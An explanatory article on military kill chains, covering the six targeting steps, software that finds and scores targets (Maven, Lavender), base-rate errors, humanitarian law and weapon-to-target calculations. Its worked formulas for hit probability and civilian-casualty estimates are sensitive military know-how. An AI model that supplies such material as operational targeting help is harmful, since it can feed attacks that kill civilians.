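# Automated kill chains and human control of lethal force

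## What a kill chain is and what automating it means

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force attacks a target. In its simplest form it has four: identify the target, send forces to it, begin the attack, and destroy the target. Soldiers call it a chain because each step depends on the others, so a break anywhere stops the attack. Defenders therefore need to disrupt only one step, for example by hiding a vehicle or jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator.

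According to EBSCO's encyclopaedia article *Kill chain*, the US Army had adopted a four-word version of the idea, "find, fix, fight, finish", by the later years of the Second World War. Software now does much of this work. Programs search drone video for vehicles, work out coordinates and suggest which weapon to use, and some weapons pick out and strike a target with nobody intervening after launch. Armed forces, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much of the chain people may hand over to machines, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens at each step.

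### The six steps

US forces use a longer version, F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of American targeting doctrine, sets out the inputs and outputs of each step. In an invented example, an army has lorries that carry ballistic missiles. One of them spends the day under trees, then drives to a clearing, raises its missile, fires, and is gone within half an hour. The other side wants to destroy it before it fires.

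The find step begins long before anyone sees the lorry. The commander has set priorities, and intelligence staff have worked out where launchers are likely to hide and assigned sensors to those places. One morning a radar aircraft detects a long vehicle on a forest track. American doctrine calls this an "emerging target", meaning only that the detection merits a closer look; it may be a timber lorry. Staff can keep watching, discard it, enter it on the no-strike list, leave it to the planners for another day, or pass it on as something that may need attacking now. The step produces a potential target, a person or object that somebody has nominated as a candidate for attack but nobody has yet approved.

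Fixing means establishing what a detected object is and exactly where it is. Staff point more sensors at the object, and a drone's camera shows a long cradle and a hydraulic arm. This step produces a positive identification, coordinates accurate enough for a weapon to use, and an estimate of how long the chance to strike it will last. In this case, the staff estimate twenty-five minutes.

During tracking, sensors follow the identified vehicle continuously while staff update that estimate. Tracking continues through the later steps until someone knows the result of the attack. Suppose the launcher drives under a motorway bridge where three other lorries have stopped, and four vehicles emerge. If the operators cannot tell which is the launcher, they have lost the track and must return to the fix step, or perhaps even to the find step.

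In the fourth step, called "target", people decide whether and how to strike. They start with the located and identified launcher, a picture of which aircraft and munitions are free, and a list of restrictions: the law of war, the force's own rules of engagement, the no-strike list, and limits on civilian harm. Staff check that the launcher is a valid target, choose a weapon, estimate the damage around it, and make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in the way. The launcher has stopped 200 metres from a farmhouse, so they pick a smaller bomb. A commander with the authority to do so then approves or refuses the strike. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements to satisfy.

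The engage step takes the approval and the chosen option as inputs and produces the order, the attack and its supervision. The crew has to receive and understand the order, and identification continues until the weapon strikes. For example, the pilot can still turn away if a school bus pulls up beside the launcher.

In the assess step, staff check whether the bomb hit and what it did, and may recommend another attack. First impressions are poor evidence, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff generally advise against recommending a second strike based on them unless a miss is confirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reported, for example, that to fully count the Serb armour aircraft had destroyed in NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign, experts had to visit the sites and see whether the bombs had hit vehicles or decoys.

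In real operations the steps overlap, and an aircraft with both a camera and missiles can carry out all six by itself, with a much shorter approval process. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely mostly on sensors and analysts, while targeting and engaging mostly require decisions.

### Planned targets and targets that turn up

Armed forces run the chain at two speeds, called deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with known targets that planners have built into a plan, either with a set time of attack or "on call", meaning that the attack is ready but has no set time. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that are found too late for the plan, or that planners knew about but left out of the current round, and it normally takes place within the current 24 hours of operations. The revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* that replaced the January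 2002 edition introduced these terms in place of "planned" and "immediate".

According to the U.S. Air Force, both deliberate and dynamic targeting can be used against buildings and vehicles. If planners expect the missile launcher to appear somewhere in the forest this week and hold an aircraft ready for it, the launcher is an on-call target. They planned the attack deliberately, though the crew will carry it out dynamically. A bridge can become a dynamic target if enemy troops reach it sooner than expected.

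The steps are the same at either speed, and officially so are the standards of intelligence, but staff have less time to work on a dynamic target and may know less about it before they attack. Air Force doctrine lists the consequences as less thought about fuse settings and the direction of attack, aircraft that arrive with the wrong munition, and a higher risk to civilians and friendly troops. The case for automating the chain is largely about dynamic targets, which give people the least time to think.

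### Why air forces wanted it faster

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. The Air Force adopted the line as an unofficial slogan and later added "engage" and "assess".

The slogan grew out of a failure in the 1991 Gulf War. American aircraft destroyed fixed targets with great success but could not catch Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, whose crews fired and drove off in less time than it took to locate them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). In *Time Critical Targeting*, an Air Force study, Marzolf found the same weakness in the Kosovo campaign, where the chain was too slow to kill an emerging target before it went back into hiding.

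Over Kosovo, the fastest runs took about 12 minutes from giving a spy plane new orders to reaching a decision and having an aircraft waiting. Fixed targets took an average of 14 days to approve because more than a dozen allied nations had a vote, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002). The same editorial describes a B-52 striking Taliban tanks in Afghanistan 19 minutes after a spotter on the ground had measured their position. The Pentagon classed 90 per cent of targets in that war as mobile or emerging. General John Jumper, a later chief of staff, wanted the process to take ten minutes or less. These figures are not strictly comparable, since some are measured until the bomb lands and others until an aircraft locks on, but the aim was clearly to strike faster.

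*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of a strike on Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m., someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a residential district. Commanders redirected a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and its bombs had hit by 3, so roughly four-fifths of the hour had passed before the bomber turned. The strike did not kill Hussein, and American soldiers captured him that December. Either the report was wrong or he had already left, and a faster kill chain would help only in the second case.

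A good part of the delay, then, came from relaying information by voice. Major General Daniel Leaf, who commanded a fighter wing in the Kosovo campaign, described two training flights to Air & Space Forces Magazine. British pilots guided by a controller's voice took about ten minutes to find their target, while American pilots who received similar information over a data link found and attacked theirs in under a minute. This is anecdotal evidence from only two flights, and Leaf was arguing for data links at the time. He also conceded that a data link doesn't help when the nearest aircraft is 20 minutes away, which is one reason the Air Force put missiles on its surveillance drones.

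Ukraine's Ministry of Defence writes in *What is the kill chain* that coordinating an artillery strike manually takes 15 to 20 minutes or more, a delay it considers unacceptable today. The ministry describes AI's main contribution as reducing the time each step takes.

These sources mostly leave in the background the risk that speeding up the kill chain will remove checks on whether to strike. Those checks are why the target step is slow. A force that has already shortened the searching and the flying will look for time to save there next. Some of what it finds will be paperwork, but it will also find the checks that kept the farmhouse from being struck.

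### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Automating the kill chain can mean using a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system. A decision-support system sorts data, nominates targets or recommends strikes, but a person decides whether to order the attack. As early as 2000, Jumper imagined a computer of this kind that would work out which aircraft and weapons to send, when, and with what refuelling, and then ask the planner, "Do you want to do this or not?" An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

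The launcher shows how far apart they are. With decision support, an officer sees a picture of this particular lorry, a map, a recommended bomb and a request for approval. With an autonomous weapon, a crew sends up a munition that circles over the forest and carries a stored description of launchers of this type. When its sensors find a match, it dives. The crew chose the area, the hour and the kind of target. Nobody chose this lorry, or knew that it was there. (A heat-seeking missile is a different case. It steers itself, but a pilot picked the aircraft it chases.)

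It would be easy to conclude that the autonomous weapon is the more automated of the two. It need not be. Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, break the six steps into 28 separate functions, from first detection to the final evaluation, and treat the level of automation as something engineers choose in the design. Some functions lend themselves to it more than others, and those that carry more risk often keep a person. Even within the target step, keeping the track and verifying the rules of engagement are very different jobs. For the launcher, the range looks roughly like this:

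| Step | By hand | Software assists | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts watch the video | Software flags possible launchers for an analyst | Software searches every feed and nominates |
| Fix | An analyst identifies the vehicle and measures its position | Software suggests an identity and coordinates | Software settles both |
| Track | An operator steers the camera | Software follows; an operator steps in when it slips | Software passes the track from sensor to sensor |
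| Target | Staff choose a weapon; a commander approves | Software ranks the options; a commander approves | The system applies criteria that people set beforehand |
| Engage | A crew aims and releases the weapon | A crew releases a weapon that guides itself | An uncrewed aircraft flies out and releases the weapon |
| Assess | Analysts study images of the site | Software compares images for an analyst | Software scores the damage |

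A force could choose the right-hand column for every step except target, and the "software assists" column for that one. Almost the whole chain would then run by itself, but because a person would still approve each strike, it would contain no autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The commander who approves a strike may know nothing about the lorry beyond what the software has put on the screen. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias. A simple autonomous munition that attacks one type of launcher in one empty stretch of forest may use far less software and leave less to it.

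Debates about control usually refer instead to a loop, meaning the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch and stop an attack but need not approve it. A human out of the loop does neither. The circling munition could work in any of these ways: it could find a match and wait for permission, give an operator fifteen seconds to cancel, or dive with its radio off. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that its forces keep a human in the loop and that a person makes the final decision to engage, though this is a government's description of its own practice. The loop terms describe a person's role in the cycle, but not how much she knows or how long she has to decide.

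### The rules a strike has to meet

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs the kill chain whether a person or a program carries out the steps. States wrote the law's central rules on attacks into the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its own wording of the basic rules as binding.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. The missile launcher is a military objective, but a mobile crane with the same radar outline and the farmer watching from his yard are not.

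Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the two. A launcher about to fire on a city may justify a risk to the family in the farmhouse, but an empty launcher on its way to a repair shop, parked beside a crowded market, almost certainly would not justify the deaths an attack would cause. The law judges attackers by what they could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone does not determine whether a strike was lawful.

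Precautions in attack are the steps attackers must take to give the other rules practical effect. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack when it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Examples include waiting five minutes for the launcher to clear a village and breaking off the attack when the school bus arrives.

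The law of war forbids attacking people who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. If the first bomb wrecks the launcher and leaves a crewman helpless on the ground, nobody may aim a second one at him. A crewman who runs for the trees with his rifle is still a lawful target, because running away doesn't count as surrendering. The two may be hard to tell apart on a drone's video.

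These rules apply unevenly across the chain. Distinction depends largely on the fix step. Proportionality belongs to the target step, where staff estimate the damage and a commander decides whether destroying the launcher justifies that damage. Precautions apply throughout, and protection of the wounded matters most when someone is considering a second strike. A system can therefore be very good at recognising launchers and still not help decide whether to attack one.

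### Three positions

Those who favour automation argue that it would save lives. People at war are tired and frightened, sometimes want revenge, and misread what they see. A machine with better sensors and no fear for itself could wait longer before firing and kill fewer civilians. Evidence could in principle settle this argument, since it is about results. The argument applies to software that advises people as well as to weapons that select their own targets.

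Others object that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, because the machine does not understand what a life is or that it is ending one. Making the machine more accurate would not resolve this objection. It applies most strongly to weapons that select people as targets. Its implications are less clear for a weapon that selects launchers but also kills the crews inside, or for an officer who approves forty target nominations in a morning.

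Another view is that killing requires human judgement and a person who can answer for it. One concern is whether any program can weigh a farmhouse against a missile. Another is that there may be wrongful killings for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, for example if the circling munition destroys a school bus even though the designers, the commander and the crew all acted reasonably. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps occur.

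## Finding, identifying and tracking targets with software

The arguments over automation depend partly on how well software performs the early steps of the chain, known as find, fix and track. In these steps, several programs run in sequence to turn pictures, radar returns and intercepted calls into the identity and position of a person or object. Most of these programs take another program's output as their input.

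### Sensors, intercepts and a single map

Armed forces collect far more information than people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts.

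Anomaly detection is one way to reduce the pile. The program compares images of the same place from different days and flags spots that depart from their usual pattern. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from that code. After training on ordinary scenes, the network rebuilds them more accurately than strange ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy marks something unusual. The unusual thing may be harmless. In the forest where the missile launcher hides, the program would flag the launcher's fresh tracks, but it would also flag the changes caused by logging in the first week of the felling season.

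Transcription and translation programs convert intercepted calls and messages into text in the analyst's language. These programs make mistakes with dialect, slang and words with more than one meaning. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes an Associated Press finding that a program used by Israel confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught that mistake, but an analyst who can't read the original would struggle to catch similar ones.

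Software can also track people through their phones. In a technique known as geofencing, a program receives a stream of phone locations and sends an alert whenever a phone enters a marked area. The alert identifies a SIM card, but the person carrying it must be identified separately, because relatives share phones and people buy SIM cards in each other's names.

Fusion software then combines these reports from many sources into a map with one entry for each presumed object. Each report has a time, a position and some measure of confidence. The hard part, called association, is working out which reports concern the same thing. A radar return at 9:02 and a camera detection forty metres away at 9:03 probably come from the same lorry on an empty forest track, but in a town they may well come from two. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such platform, Palantir's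 MetaConstellation, which takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media. Separate models process each kind of data, and operators can write rules that trigger an alert. The description draws on Palantir's own account, and the paper warns that journalists often repeat the company's marketing.

Fusion can wrongly combine data about separate things. If a timber driver parks beside the launcher, the software may link his phone to it. It can also treat two reports that trace back to the same informant as independent confirmation. An officer who sees only the symbol on the map can't detect either error.

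Checking the data before it enters the software would help. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the guest in Klonick, Feldstein and Patja's *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (2026), doubts that much checking happens. Forces buy these systems because people can't go through so much raw intelligence, so they enter it with the noise included and hope the software will sort it out.

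### Recognising objects

An object detector receives a picture and returns boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1, such as "launcher, 0.83". Many detectors use a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the pixels. Each filter responds strongly to one local pattern, such as an edge or a corner. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels, and the last layer turns them into labels and scores. To train the network, people label thousands of images, and the training process adjusts the filters until the network's output matches the labels.

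Staff then choose the minimum score at which a box appears on the screen. At 0.9 they will see few cranes but miss some launchers, and lowering the minimum to 0.5 will show them nearly every launcher along with many cranes. A score of 0.83 means an 83 per cent chance that the object is a launcher only if someone has checked the scores against similar images and found that about 83 per cent of objects with that score were launchers.

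Detectors work best on pictures that resemble their training images. According to Feldstein, the success rates of models in the US Maven programme fell from 70 per cent in dusty places like Afghanistan to below 30 per cent in the forests of the Philippines. He doesn't say whether the percentages count missed objects, false detections or both. Weather can have a similar effect. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers working with Maven noticed an algorithm performing worse as conditions changed and had to go back to its developers. An enemy will also try to make the pictures unfamiliar with nets, paint and decoys.

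A correct detection can still lead to a wrongful strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book about the programme, describes an example from the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew an arm off a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding who was inside.

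People watching video make this kind of mistake without software too. *Above the law* (2023) recounts an Israeli strike in Gaza on 16 July 2014 that killed four children and injured four more, after drone operators had identified them as Hamas operatives. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) covers a 2018 strike in Somalia in which an American team logged everyone who got into a pickup and mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for one adult man. People clearly identify targets poorly sometimes, but two cases don't supply a human error rate, and without one nobody can say whether the software is more accurate.

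### Scoring people

A launcher can be recognised by its appearance, but a fighter out of uniform looks like his neighbours. Software that nominates people as targets therefore uses what they do and whom they know. It takes in data on each person, such as calls to known members of an armed group, places visited, online contacts and matches from street cameras, and gives each person a score.

One common method is the random forest. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone has called a known member more than five times or whether it has spent a night near a base. A random forest combines hundreds of these trees, each trained on a different random part of the data, and the score is the share of trees that classify the phone's user as a member. The training data covers people whom intelligence staff have already labelled as members or non-members.

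The decision trees use whatever distinguishes fighters from civilians in the data, and much of that comes from living among fighters. A fighter's brother phones fighters, and so does the man who repairs their cars. Such models often class civilians as combatants, according to *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute in 2026.

Face recognition, which often supplies one of the inputs, compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces. Some face is always the most similar, even when the right person isn't in the database, so a badly set threshold produces matches to strangers. Clearview AI, which has offered its service to Ukraine, claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider the system's overall reliability unclear.

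### Locating and following

Once a target has been identified, location software uses phone signals, camera sightings and images to estimate where it is, and returns coordinates with a time attached. The position may be accurate to a few metres if it comes from satellite navigation, or cover several streets if it comes from phone masts. It also goes out of date. If a phone was in a house last night, its owner was there too, provided that he had it with him, but he may have left since.

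A tracker receives a sequence of video frames. For each new frame, it uses every object's last position and speed to predict where the object should be, then matches these predictions to the new detections. It returns a path for each object, labelled with a fixed number. Errors can occur when objects cross or disappear from view. If the launcher drives under a motorway bridge among three other lorries, an operator who loses sight of it usually realises this, but a tracker may put the launcher's numbered box around a timber lorry. Everything staff had established about the launcher is then attached to the wrong vehicle on the screen.

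People are harder to follow than lorries. Software can match them between cameras by their faces or the way they walk, but Airwars points out that it may pick out the wrong person because he looks like someone on the target list or takes similar routes.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system that joins these programs is the US military's Maven Smart System, the platform that soldiers use. It came out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 when Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main company involved. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

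The version at Central Command used 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put yellow boxes around possible targets, and people confirm or reject the labels. The same screen shows which aircraft or weapons are available, and analysts use it to send strike requests to commanders. Cukor says that before such tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. More recently, the platform has added language models that can answer questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. US forces relied on the system in the 2026 war with Iran.

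The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people using it did the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco's August 2024 policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war that began in 2003. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

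This comparison is between an exercise and a war. In Scarlet Dragon, units work up from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets, while the Iraq cell faced real enemies who hid and shot back. The two headcounts may not measure the same thing either, since a cell also benefits from the work of staff outside it. Probasco does not define "performance" in the passage, and she gives no number of targets, no times and no count of mistakes. She studied how the Army managed to develop the software, using interviews and a visit to one exercise, and she states that the details of the system are not her focus. Maven very probably saves a great deal of labour, but this evidence is too weak to support the much stronger claim of a hundredfold saving at equal quality.

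The claim has grown with repetition. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* still presented it as a comparison with the Iraq cell. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* said the corps had used AI to reduce "a team of 2,000 to just 20", a cut that Probasco does not describe.

Evidence about accuracy in combat is even more limited. Shabibi looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. His headline goes further and reports an increase. Any increase is hard to attribute to the software, because the United States keeps secret which strikes used it and other conditions were changing. For example, the Trump White House had loosened the rules of engagement before the 2018 strike on the pickup, as The Intercept reports. The military itself may not be able to settle the matter,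 since it can't measure how often the software was wrong without a record of when it was used. Asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a specific attack, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Israel's systems are more contentious, partly because their proposed targets include people as well as objects. Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants, and "Where's Daddy?" tracks them so that the military knows where to strike. Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones* credits such technologies with raising the number of buildings identified as targets from 50 a year to 100 a day.

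The main public account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military used it knowing that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. Officers had around 20 seconds to judge each name. In a passage quoted by longform.social, one officer said that "Where's Daddy?" was used to find marked men when they were at home with their families. *AI on the battlefield*, an opinion column in Dawn, describes Lavender as using a score from 0 to 100 that takes family ties and intercepted calls into account.

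The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Newswav's *Artificial intelligence has brought a new way of war* reports that the military also denies deliberately targeting civilians. The two descriptions of the technology may be compatible, since a database that cross-references phone records with lists of suspects and sorts people by score could fit both. The two sides disagree mainly about what officers did with the results, and whether a high score was in practice enough to make someone a target.

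Later reporting has confirmed some of the background. In February 2025 an investigation described Israel's use of American commercial AI models in the war. Khlaaf called it the first confirmation that militaries were using such models directly in warfare, in AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* (2025). Feldstein adds that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was collecting around a million Palestinian phone calls a day, ran out of space on its own servers, and moved the data to Microsoft's in the Netherlands and Ireland. Israel therefore had the kind of data a system like Lavender would need. The 37,000 and 10 per cent figures still depend on the officers' accounts, although commentators often repeat the first as settled fact, as *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* by Savage Minds does. The 37,000 refers to people who were marked, not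 necessarily approved for attack or killed.

### Why most of the flags can be wrong

An error rate of 10 per cent is very hard to achieve when fighters are a small part of the population, although it may sound like what a moderately good classifier would manage.

In a hypothetical example, software screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. It detects 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 980,000 people. Although the 2 per cent error rate is small, it applies to so many people that the software flags more non-fighters (19,600) than fighters (18,000).

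| | 2% of others wrongly flagged | 0.2% of others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Others flagged | 19,600 | 1,960 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 90% |

In the middle column more than half the people on the list are not fighters. Yet the software has classified nearly 98 per cent of the population correctly, and a supplier could honestly advertise that figure. To get the list to 90 per cent, the rate of false flags has to fall by a factor of ten. (The inputs are made up. That the middle column adds up to 37,600 names, close to the number in +972's report, tells us nothing about Lavender.)

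The result depends on the base rate, the share of fighters among the people screened. If the same software screened only 100,000 people and all 20,000 fighters were among them, it would wrongly flag 1,600 people, and 92 per cent of its list would be correct. The same program can therefore do well in tests on a sample in which half the people are fighters and do badly on a whole city. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure should say what it is a percentage of. The 10 per cent error rate in +972's account is a share of the people on the list, so a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked in error.

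All this assumes that somebody knows who the 20,000 fighters are, but usually nobody does. An armed group that also governs a territory employs police officers, clerks and cooks, and some of its members left years ago or help only occasionally. The law generally protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, so their protection depends on their conduct, but a database has to record it as a yes or a no. Armed forces have at times defined targets very broadly. According to the Dawn column, the United States treated "military age males" as legitimate targets in its drone strikes in Pakistan.

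If the labels used to train software are too broad, its results will be too, and tests that use the same labels won't reveal the problem. Suppose one in ten of the 20,000 people labeled "fighters" is really a clerk whom it is unlawful to attack. Then about 1,800 of the 18,000 flags that the tests count as correct would also be wrong.

### How errors travel along the chain

Airwars and its partners follow a fictional strike through the whole pipeline. Anomaly detection picks out twelve unusual sites in a town, including a disused community centre where trucks come and go. A phone enters the geofenced area and sends a text, and the words "launching soon" in the machine translation trigger an emergency procedure. Software matches the SIM card to a thirty-year-old called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the level at which the system classes people as members of the opposing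 army. The evidence includes six calls to soldiers, translated social media posts and three trips past a base. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the file and confirms the rating. A drone then films four people loading what the software labels as crates. The software classes the people as military-aged males by their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike.

An attack can go wrong even if no single program performs badly. If an attack depends on five steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With ten such steps, it is about 60 per cent.

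Real errors are not independent. Programs share data, so one wrong SIM registration would corrupt Christo's name, score and location together. They also work in the same conditions, so fog that spoils detection also spoils tracking. An early error also affects how people handle later steps. If "launching soon" referred to a market stall, the mistranslation started the three-minute clock and gave the analyst a reason to see the crates as weapons.

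If the five steps always failed on the same cases, all five would be right 95 per cent of the time, rather than the 77 per cent expected if their errors were independent. But shared errors make checking less useful. Two independent checks that each miss 5 per cent of errors will both miss only 0.25 per cent. If both rely on the same faulty record, they can miss the full 5 per cent, twenty times as many. Officers will feel sure of a target when the phone data, the risk score and the camera all identify the same man, but they should feel much less sure if all three relied on one entry in a telephone company's register.

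Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, makes a similar argument about language models: a partly invented intelligence assessment could feed a target recommendation that someone approves within seconds. These accounts describe how errors could spread. The Airwars story is an illustration and can't show how often real chains fail in this way. Khlaaf, whose institute worked on it, told Democracy Now! that baseline accuracy is 30 to 60 per cent and that this is little different from indiscriminate targeting, but she didn't say which task she meant. The share of vehicles that a detector finds is different from the share of a target list that is correct, so a poor figure for one doesn't imply the same figure for the other. The mechanism is still convincing, and the forces that hold the data should measure how often it occurs.

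### Who can build one

Feldstein expects full targeting systems like Maven to remain with a small group of capable militaries for the near future, while AI on individual devices spreads faster. He disagrees with the common assumption that full systems will soon be everywhere, because an AI model is only one layer of a targeting system. The system also needs current data from satellites, drones and intercepts, which take years to build up. The algorithms need labelled images from the terrain where they will operate. Storage and computing are expensive; Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, is worth $1.2 billion. A force also needs a command structure that can act on the output and enough munitions to strike the targets.

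The weak point in this argument is that states can rent some of the layers. Israel, whose military is one of the most technically advanced in the world, lacked server space and contracted for more. States can also buy labelled images and commercial satellite pictures. Decades of intercepts and informants are harder to acquire, and Feldstein's argument seems sound for those.

His view is compatible with the worry about errors and in one respect strengthens it. A poorer force would find it hardest to copy the layers that reduce mistakes, such as fresh data from several independent sources and models trained on local terrain. It could still buy the software that turns whatever data it has into a list of names.

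## Choosing weapons and approving strikes at speed

Most of the target step remains after targets are nominated. Staff choose a weapon for each target, estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure, and take legal advice. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. Software can do much of the calculation, but it can also send commanders far more requests for approval than before, which leaves less time for each one unless more people share the work.

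### Matching a weapon to a target

Staff first decide what damage they want to cause. Wrecking the missile launcher in its forest clearing takes one bomb landing close by, while closing a runway takes several craters in the right places. They then work out each weapon's chance of causing that damage, which depends mostly on how accurate the weapon is and how close it has to land.

Engineers express accuracy as circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, and a weapon destroys the target whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of success is:

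P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

A bomb with a CEP of 5 metres that can wreck a launcher from up to 5 metres away has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. A bigger bomb with the same CEP that works from 10 metres has a chance of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, but its blast also reaches further towards the farmhouse. Two of the smaller bombs would have a 75 per cent chance if their misses were independent, which they won't be if both crews have the same wrong coordinates. These chances also depend on the lorry being a launcher.

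Matching gets harder with several targets. Suppose aircraft A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and an 80 per cent chance of destroying a radar, while aircraft B's chances are 70 and 20 per cent. If A attacks the launcher and B the radar, the expected number of targets destroyed is 1.1. Swapping them raises it to 1.5, even though A is more likely than B to destroy the launcher. With ten aircraft and ten targets there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, and a computer can find the best one almost instantly. Which one is best depends on values that people have entered, such as how much more a launcher matters than a radar.

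Without Maven, the US military's targeting platform, Army staff match munitions and obtain permission by hand, which Probasco describes as inefficient and prone to error. Maven passes the request from the analyst to the decision-maker, then to the firing unit, and then back to analysts who examine the damage.

### Estimating civilian harm

To estimate civilian harm, staff draw a circle around the aim point, with a radius that depends on the weapon, and look at the buildings inside it. A simple estimate for each building is:

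expected casualties = floor area × people per square metre × share of them harmed

A house of 200 square metres with three people per 100 square metres at night would hold six people. If the blast would harm half of them, the estimate is three. Staff can then recalculate with a smaller bomb, a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, or a different hour. Software does this well because it can look up the buildings and their usual number of occupants, repeat the calculation for every available weapon, and show the option with the lowest estimate.

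The estimate of civilian casualties depends on how the database classifies each building. Suppose a school of 800 square metres holds 160 children on a weekday morning. If the database lists it as a barracks, the program will count everyone inside as a soldier and estimate zero civilians. The arithmetic is correct, and the commander who reads the estimate has no reason to suspect an error.

Some forces also set a number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs a more senior officer's approval. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) reports a claim by Israeli intelligence sources that in Gaza the accepted number reached, and occasionally exceeded, 100 for a single suspected Hamas combatant. People choose these limits, even when a program applies them. Because proportionality has no formula, keeping expected casualties below the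 limit doesn't make a strike lawful.

### What the approver sees

The lawyer checks the strike against the law of war and the force's own rules of engagement. Software can help with part of this, for instance by comparing coordinates with the no-strike list, but that won't protect the school if nobody has put it on the list. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, the blogger benvanroo breaks the Army's exercises into six steps, one of which is filtering potential targets for lawful ones, and estimates that Maven could perform four of the six in 2024.

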